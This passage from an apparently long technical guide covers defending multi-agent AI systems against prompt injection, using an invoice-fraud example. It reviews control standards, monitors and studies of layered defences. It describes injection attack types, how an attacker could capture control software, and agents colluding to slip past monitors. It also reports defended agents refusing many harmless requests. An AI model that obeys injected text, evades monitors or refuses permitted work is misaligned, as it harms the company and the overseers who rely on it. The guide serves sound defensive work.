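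The response to a refusal depends on the reason for it. If the officer suspects fraud, the company should isolate the supplier's mailbox and hold other invoices from it. If the officer refuses because the goods arrived damaged, isolating the mailbox would only delay legitimate work. The officer should therefore enter a reason on the approval screen, and software should isolate a source only if the reason suggests an attack.

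An automatic response to one alert can also trigger more alerts. Suppose the system responds to an alert by removing the records agent's permission to edit the register. The agent keeps trying to finish its work, the software denies each attempt, and a monitor that counts denied actions raises further alerts. The monitor should exclude denials caused by the restriction, or a single false alarm could shut the agent down.

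Finally, an order to stop may not take effect. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), another draft, describes how an order may pass through several components before it reaches the enforcement points, each of which may apply it, reject it or fail to apply it. If the company revokes the records agent's access and only the message router confirms, the agent may still be able to edit the register. Staff should treat the revocation as incomplete until every enforcement point has confirmed it.

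### When a control is down

The company has to decide in advance what stops when each control is unavailable. For the invoice system, the choices might be:

| Control that is down | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Identity or permission service | All tool calls by agents | Work that staff do by hand |
| Trust labels | Payments and changes to the register | Reading and drafting |
| Approval system | Actions that need a person's approval | Actions below the limit for review |
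| Monitor | Irreversible actions, including all payments | Reversible actions, which staff review later from the log |
| Log | Every action with a lasting effect | Drafts that staff can discard |

The joint guidance calls this kind of partial operation "graceful degradation". It is safer than a single switch because staff who can still do some work have less reason to turn off the checks.

Monitoring is easy to overlook here because payments can go through without it. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown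 mechanisms all work.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and test powerful agents, though National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices can also apply to companies that use agents. The invoice fraud wouldn't count as one of these incidents, because the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, but the advice on monitors is still useful in that case.

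Failing closed lets an attacker who can crash the labelling software stop every payment. The company therefore needs a manual route for urgent invoices, such as an officer who phones the supplier and then pays through the bank's website. Unlike the other controls, the stop control has to work when everything else is down, so it can't depend on the approval system or the decision point.

### The control software as a target

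Connecting the controls gives an attacker a more valuable target. Someone who can edit the central policy could remove the rule on untrusted accounts, and every enforcement point relying on it would then let the payment through. Yang and colleagues warn that central oversight can improve visibility but also make a failure of the control software more damaging. They found little systematic evidence on such failures, so a company can't look up how likely they are.

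The main protection is that no single component should be able to complete a theft. The payment service can enforce a few fixed rules whatever the central decision point allows, such as never paying an account that is missing from the register. Different administrators should manage the policy, the register and the log, and changing the policy should require two people. An attacker who took over the decision point would still need to get a false account into the register.

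The joint guidance also recommends running agents in enclaves without write access to the logs, and having several independent monitoring systems check agents' reports against those logs. But if all the monitors get their data from one message router, an attacker who controls it can mislead them all at once.

If the decision point uses a language model, that model, like a monitor, should be able to add holds but never lift them.

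### Five questions for checking the design

Yang and colleagues describe every defence by five properties: the path it targets, what it can observe, where it can intervene, what it has to trust and what it can recover. Describing the rebuilt invoice system's defences this way reveals several gaps.

| Question | What the design covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which path is blocked? | An account number that travels from an email into a payment | A false phone number that reaches the register first |
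| What is observed? | Messages and tool calls that pass through the enforcement points | Phone calls, the supplier's own systems and any channel outside the router |
| Where can the system intervene? | Before a change to the register and before a transfer | After the criminal has withdrawn the money |
| What must the company trust? | The signed contracts, the signing keys, the payment service and the officer | An employee who can replace a stored contract |
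| What can staff recover? | Register entries, tokens and unused approvals | Money that the bank can't recall |

The phone number is the most serious gap. The register holds suppliers' contact details as well as their accounts. Suppose the criminal's first email asks only to change the supplier's phone number, which looks harmless because it involves no money. A month later, a second email asks to change the bank account. If the approval screen takes the phone number from the register, the officer calls the criminal, who confirms the account, and the company loses $48,000 even though all nine checks worked as designed.

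Yang and colleagues call this the difference between local protection and path closure. A control may block one step of an attack while another route to the same harm stays open. Here, the company can close the other route by protecting phone numbers as strictly as bank accounts, or by having the approval software take the phone number from the signed contract.

The answers can also go out of date when a new agent, a changed message route or a further delegation breaks an assumption the defence relies on, sometimes mid-task. The company should repeat the exercise whenever it adds an agent or a tool, and its software should refuse messages from any agent the exercise hasn't covered.

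### Specifications for connecting controls

A company that buys agents and security products from several vendors needs a common way to connect them. Two specifications define technical interfaces for this, and official guidance covers which controls to use.

#### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard defines how security software can intervene while an agent runs. It became public as version 0.1.0 in May 2026, and OWASP (2026) announced in September that the standard had joined its project on generative AI security. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes the standard's three parts. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor and sells products that use the standard.

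Hooks are points where the program running an agent pauses before an action and consults separate software, called a Guardian Agent. The Guardian Agent can permit the action, deny it, modify it, ask about it or defer it. Hooks cover events such as tool calls, memory writes and the creation of subagents. Traces record the agent's decisions in formats that existing security tools can read. The inventory lists the agent's models, tools and data sources, and is updated as they change.

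OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, an unfinished specification with the same three parts, gives an example of a modification. An agent asks for every field of every customer record. The guardian rewrites the query to return only the names and ID numbers of up to 100 customers, and the agent continues with its task. In the draft's example of using the inventory, software disables a newly added tool that fails a policy check.

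In the invoice system, a hook on memory writes could hold the change to the register, and a hook on tool calls could hold the payment. The standard supplies the shared interface, and each vendor builds its own controls behind it. Only a small core is mandatory. Tracking where data came from is an optional layer, so two products could both follow the standard even if only one can trace the account number to the email. A buyer should ask which layers a product supports.

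Some practical work also remained when the preview appeared. The roadmap in the *Agent Control Standard* repository scheduled a sample guardian for version 1. Extensions to let A2A and the Model Context Protocol support denials and modifications would follow only in version 3.

Microsoft has a separate specification with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification. It defines eight points, from start-up to shutdown, where software can check an agent. Each check can allow an action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it. A company can write a policy once, such as a ban on an email agent writing to outside addresses, and apply it to agents built with different frameworks and programming languages. Checks fail closed, meaning that an error in a check blocks the agent's action.

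None of the eight points is specifically for messages between agents. A handover from the intake agent to the orchestrator would count as output from the first and input to the second, so the company has to make sure the handover includes the trust label.

#### The joint guidance

The May 2026 guidance from the six cyber agencies covers a much wider range of controls. It spans design, development, deployment and operation, with separate advice for developers, vendors and operators. Its layered design places controls wherever information enters or leaves the system and strictly limits handovers between agents. It also separates roles, so the agent that reads a document is not the one that acts on it. Under the guidance, companies should give agents little access and autonomy at first, expand both as evaluations allow, and withdraw them after failures.

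The guidance also recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding harm caused by interactions between components, even when none of them is faulty. It suits the phone number problem, which testing each check separately would miss.

The agencies leave the implementation details to the reader. For example, they recommend lowering an agent's trust level after an anomaly, but they don't set a threshold or define a format for sending the new level to the other controls. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance closely and still build systems that can't exchange trust labels. The agencies also don't specify the order in which the checks should run.

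#### NIST's planned overlay

NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls for computer systems. A control overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular technology by selecting controls, modifying them and adding guidance. NIST has a project to write overlays for AI, and the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists multi-agent systems as one of five proposed use cases.

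The page, updated on 20 October 2026, has no draft of the multi-agent overlay. Its only overlay text is an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, such as systems that screen job applications. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes multi-agent systems in general terms, as agents that cooperate towards complex goals with limited human supervision, but doesn't select controls for them. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST planned to draft them one use case at a time.

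NIST also plans broader guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The practices NIST published with two other agencies in October deal mainly with training and testing.

Companies that already use SP 800-53 don't have to wait for the overlay. Aurelius and Vitruvius match 33 of its existing controls to agent systems. For example, separation of duties means that the agent proposing an action never approves it, and audit records must cover the full chain of delegation. Their mapping is unofficial, and a company that adopts it may have to revise its choices once NIST publishes a draft.

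## How much protection the layers give together

In theory, the rebuilt invoice system stops the fraud. The company also needs to know what share of attacks would still get through. It can't work this out by testing each control separately, because the share depends on whether the controls miss the same attacks.

### Four defences on six agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four defences separately and then together. Their system analyses financial documents. It has an orchestrator and five specialist agents, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. The attacker can plant text in material the agents read but doesn't control any agent. Paul and Nandy defined 14 types of attack in four categories:

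- Direct attacks (three types) put instructions in the user's request.
- Tool attacks (four types) hide instructions in documents, tool results or tool descriptions.
- Message attacks (four types) pass instructions from one agent to another.
- Orchestrator attacks (three types) disrupt how the orchestrator assigns tasks, combines results or decides when to stop.

They prepared 50 payloads, or attack texts, for each type of attack, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. They tested every type on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old, and reported the highest of the three success rates.

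The defences are versions of controls described earlier. Message signing adds a signature and a record of origin to each message. A sanitiser at every agent's boundary checks each message's format and length and looks for instructions in it. Limited tool access gives each agent only the tools for its role. An anomaly detector looks for unexpected recipients, volumes and sequences of messages. In the baseline, the agents' only defence was safety instructions in their prompts.

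| Attack category | Baseline | Signing | Sanitiser | Limited tools | Anomaly detector | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Message | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

No single defence worked well in every category. Limited tool access, for example, stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but an attacker can also misuse the tools an agent is supposed to have.

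Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% is the average of the baseline rates, weighted by the number of attack types in each category. The same calculation for the last column gives a lower figure than theirs:

(3 × 3.8% + 4 × 4.6% + 4 × 1.2% + 3 × 3.4%) / 14 = 3.2%

They don't explain the difference. By either figure, the defences stopped nearly nine in ten of the attacks that had succeeded in the baseline.

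### Whether the defences failed independently

The table also allows a rough test of independence. The sanitiser cut direct attacks from 19% to 8.4%, so it let through 44% of those that would have succeeded. The anomaly detector let through 74%, and the other two defences let through all of them. If the defences fail independently, the success rate with all four should be

19% × 0.44 × 0.74 = 6.2%

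| Attack category | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Message | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator | 1.3% | 3.4% |

Orchestrator attacks were the only ones that got through more often than they would if the layers failed independently, with more than twice as many getting through as expected. A shared weakness in the defences could explain this, but the data aren't enough to establish one.

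One reason is that the numbers are small. The orchestrator category has 150 payloads, so the prediction is about two successful attacks and the result is about five. A gap of three could easily be chance. These counts are approximate because none of the four combined rates matches a whole number of attacks out of 150 or 200, and Paul and Nandy don't explain how they calculated the rates. Another reason is that each reported rate is the highest among three models. The rates with the sanitiser and with the anomaly detector may therefore come from different models, in which case their product doesn't describe any real system.

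Some attacks may also be harder to stop than others. Suppose 20 attacks succeed against an undefended system, ten of them crude and ten subtle. Two filters share no components and work in completely different ways, but each stops the crude attacks and misses the subtle ones. Each lets through half the attacks, so if their failures were independent, five attacks would be expected to pass both. Instead, all ten subtle attacks do. If one filter stopped only the crude attacks and the other only the subtle ones, none would pass both. Each of Paul and Nandy's categories mixes several types of attack, so this kind of specialisation could explain why the layers stopped more attacks than independence predicts in the other three categories.

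The LLM judges described earlier miss many of the same harmful actions. Chenglin Yang estimated that the difficulty of the cases explains 32% to 62% of the excess overlap, depending on the method.

### Doubts about message signing

Paul and Nandy credit message signing with a 91% fall in message attacks, from 31% to 2.8%. They argue that injected instructions can't produce a valid signature. Signing is a good defence against an outsider who inserts a message into the channel, but it doesn't stop a manipulated agent from signing harmful messages with its own valid key.

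The 2.8% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's account of signing, which lists three of the four types of message attack as ones it prevents. In the fourth, an agent sends so much text that the recipient's instructions no longer fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. This type succeeded 28% of the time in the baseline. If signing didn't affect it, the average for the category couldn't fall below 28% ÷ 4 = 7%. The sanitiser had no effect on message attacks, although its length limit is meant to stop this type.

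One possible explanation is that the test put unsigned messages straight into the channel. Signing would block nearly all of those, but the result would then not apply to agents manipulated by outside text, which are the main danger in the invoice fraud. The company shouldn't expect signatures to stop nine in ten message attacks.

### Fixed attacks and missing reviewers

Paul and Nandy refined the payloads to get past the safety instructions in the prompts, then used the same payloads, unchanged, to test the four defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review of 78 studies in which such attackers succeeded over 85% of the time against leading defences. The combined rate of 3% or 4% therefore probably understates how often an attacker who studies the system would succeed.

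No person reviewed any action in the test, so the results don't show how much an approval step would add. Even in tests where software can escalate, the result depends on how researchers count an escalation. In Chenglin Yang's study, one LLM judge sent 47 of 560 harmful actions to a person instead of blocking or allowing them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every escalation counted as a catch and 9.8% if none did. No reviewers took part, but if they had caught 60% of the escalated actions, the rate would have been

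1.4% + 0.4 × 8.4% = 4.8%

Counting escalations as catches reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that escalated most. A company comparing products should therefore ask how many of the reported catches depend on a human reviewer, especially since reviewers often approve harmful actions.

### Common-cause failure

In the invoice fraud, the common cause is the altered register, but it could also be a shared model or credential. If the invoice company uses one model as its intake agent, email filter and monitor, wording that fools the model in the first role may well fool it in the other two. A stolen credential can be worse. If one administrator's password gives access to the payment rules, the supplier register and the log, a thief can change all three even if every layer works correctly.

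Reliability engineers describe the shared part of the risk with a beta factor, the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that also defeats the others. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks and the beta factor is 20%. Then 2% of attacks get past every layer, and each layer separately misses about 8.2% of the rest. With *k* layers, the share of attacks that gets through is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082*ᵏ*

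| Number of layers | Attacks missed if independent | Attacks missed with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

A fourth layer of the same kind would barely reduce the 2.1% of attacks that get past the first three, but one that misses attacks for a different reason, such as a phone call to the supplier, would reduce that share to 0.2% if it also missed 10% of attacks.

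Chenglin Yang expresses such overlap as a number of independent layers. If several layers together miss a share *P* of harmful actions, and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, they are worth

ln *P* / ln *g*

independent layers. The pair of LLM judges described earlier was worth 1.3. When escalations counted as misses, four judges were worth about 1.7, while one judge combined with fixed text-matching rules was worth 1.9 to 2.1. The rules had their own weakness, however. In a set of cases from areas they weren't written for, such as cloud security, they missed 53% of the harmful actions.

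A layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but for every group of three judges, they caught none of the attacks that all three judges had missed. A company choosing its next layer should test candidates on the attacks that get past its existing layers.

Buying tools from different suppliers may not remove common causes of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial shared failure. Two security products written with coding agents could therefore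 contain the same bug.

Layers can also miss the same attacks because they check for the same thing. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor and a guardian agent, both of which check actions one at a time. On coding tasks, each reduced a compromised agent's attack success by 60 percentage points, but neither gave measurable protection against agents that colluded. Running both would probably not help much against collusion. None of the four defences in the study worked against every kind of attack.

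### Removing one defence at a time

An ablation study switches off one part of a system at a time to measure what each part contributes. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) ran one on BARBICAN, their own research group's gateway, which screens tool calls for injections. They used 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious.

| Version of the gateway | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
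|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.7% | 4.2% |
| Without the arbitrator, a small model that judges borderline inputs | 75.3% | 4.2% |
| Without the memory of past attack patterns | 78.6% | 2.5% |
| Without the stage that sets the thresholds | 74.2% | 3.7% |
| Without the hand-written rules that send some inputs to review | 73.2% | 4.0% |

Each part seems to contribute something, though removing the memory also cut the number of harmless prompts blocked by 40%. The arbitrator seems to be responsible for about 5 percentage points of detection. But this depends on what the gateway does with the 7,453 borderline inputs that the arbitrator would have judged:

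- In the version in the table, the later stages treat those inputs as allowed, and 674 decisions change.
- If the inputs stay unresolved, the gateway blocks most of them by default, and 135 decisions change.
- If the gateway uses its normal fallback and treats a missing answer as "malicious", 12 decisions change, and all 12 are improvements.

Most of the protection therefore came from the rule that blocks unresolved inputs, not from the arbitrator's judgement. To confirm this, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş left the arbitrator in place but replaced its answers with a constant, first always "malicious" and then always "benign". The two versions differed on only 152 inputs, all of them attacks, so no answer from the arbitrator could have kept a harmless prompt from being blocked. Replacing the arbitrator with a much stronger classifier hardly changed the results.

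Switching off the finance officer's approval is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that the payment service pays every invoice, the officer gets credit for all the fraud that the approval step stops. If it means that the service holds every invoice, the officer gets credit only for letting genuine suppliers get paid. For the test to be fair, evaluators have to state which they mean. In a sample of 19 layered defences, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found 16 whose parts had been removed or isolated to measure their contributions, but only one with a full account of what happened to the inputs the missing part would have handled.

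### What the layers cost

Paul and Nandy's system adds little delay. Signing adds 3 milliseconds per message and the sanitiser adds 12, so a task with 15 messages takes 225 milliseconds longer, an increase of 4.7%. The anomaly detector adds no delay because it runs alongside the agents.

False alarms could cost more. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 15-message task is

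1 − 0.977¹⁵ ≈ 29%

Paul and Nandy don't report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed, so the real effect is unknown.

An attack has to get past every layer, but adding layers also tends to block more legitimate actions, because any one layer can block them. Four layers that each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions would together block nearly 8% if their errors were independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of safeguards around a chatbot and found that the complete stack let through more attacks and refused more harmless requests than the results for individual layers suggested.

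#### The multi-agent security tax

Defences can also make agents less willing to work together. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction meant to cause an explosion. One kind of defence added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The other was a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled an unrelated malicious request. To measure cooperation, they counted how many unusual but harmless requests the agents accepted.

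| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to also stop them spreading | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Vaccine in which the agent refuses | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Vaccine in which it also warns other agents | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions improved security by about 11 percentage points, but agents then rejected many more harmless requests. In the invoice company, such agents might refuse a genuine change of bank account. The vaccines did not measurably increase these refusals. These figures are averages over five old OpenAI models, and results varied widely between them. On GPT-4o mini, for example, the simpler vaccine made no difference to security. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents cooperate on real work.

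Newer defences vary just as much in how far they reduce task completion and how many tokens they use. *AgentSys* (2026) tested variants of its own design with GPT-4o mini. With no defence, attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time and the agent completed 63.5% of ordinary tasks. A variant that sanitised aggressively reduced attack success to 0.2%, but task completion fell to 50.9%. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) compares three defences that use language models, which needed 1.4, 2.0 and 7.7 times as many tokens per question as an undefended system. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens.

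Security controls may not have to reduce the number of tasks a system completes. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines checks inside each agent with rules on which agents may contact each other and what they may send. Where fixed rules aren't enough, a separate model does the checking, so the agents don't judge their own actions. On six test sets with three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the combination reduced attack success by 71.5% to 86.3%. Any difference in task performance from the unprotected system was within the margin of error, so a small loss is still possible.

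### Why results from different tests can't be compared

Paul and Nandy's defences stopped about 87% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, by their own figures, slightly more than MAS-Guard did. This doesn't show that their defences are better, because the tests differed. Paul and Nandy used the worst result from three old models on attacks they had written themselves, while Kachuee and colleagues averaged MAS-Guard's results over existing test sets with newer models.

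The term "attack success rate" has no fixed meaning. Suppose the invoice company tests the fraud 100 times against its five agents. At least one agent follows the hidden text in 60 runs, so the success rate is 60% if each of those runs counts as a success. Measured per agent, the rate is 18%, because agents follow the text in 90 of 500 cases. If only theft counts, the rate is 12%, because money leaves the bank in 12 runs.

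An attack's success rate can depend entirely on whether success means compromising an agent or causing an unauthorised action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a system in which a validator agent approves actions and an executor carries them out. An attack on the validator's memory made it forge an approval in every trial. Without further checks, the executor always carried out the unauthorised action. When software independently checked each action's token and the policy, the executor never did, although the attack still compromised the validator every time. With the checks on, the attack's success rate was therefore 100% by the first definition and 0% by the second.

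A system can also have a serious problem despite a rate of 0%. In a second attack on the same system, no unauthorised action went through with or without the checks, but the validator became so strict that it blocked about half of the legitimate tasks.

Yang and colleagues audited 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems and found inconsistencies throughout. The 13 that calculated an attack success rate used different units and definitions of success. Yang and colleagues recommend stating the unit and the definition, and reporting performance on ordinary tasks separately. An overall rate also doesn't show where a defence worked. An attack that stops at the intake agent counts as zero, the same as one that reaches the payment service before failing.

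Little of the research in the audit measures protection. Only 16 of the 42 evaluations that tested an attack or failure also tested a defence. The audit also provides little evidence about systems in which outside agents join and leave, such as one that admits suppliers' own invoicing agents. Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluations, and the other two allowed only limited spawning under a single administrator.

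Paul and Nandy also don't report a single-agent comparison, so their 31.2% figure doesn't show that six agents are more vulnerable than one. Only six of the 21 relevant evaluations in the audit included such a comparison.

A company therefore has to measure its own system, and confirming a low attack success rate takes many test attacks. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes 300 attacks with no success, and showing that it is under 0.1% takes 3,000. Rewording one attack 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent attacks, and the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. The company should also give some testers full knowledge of the defences and let them change their attacks after each failure. It should test the finance officer too, with planted payment requests like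 those described earlier.
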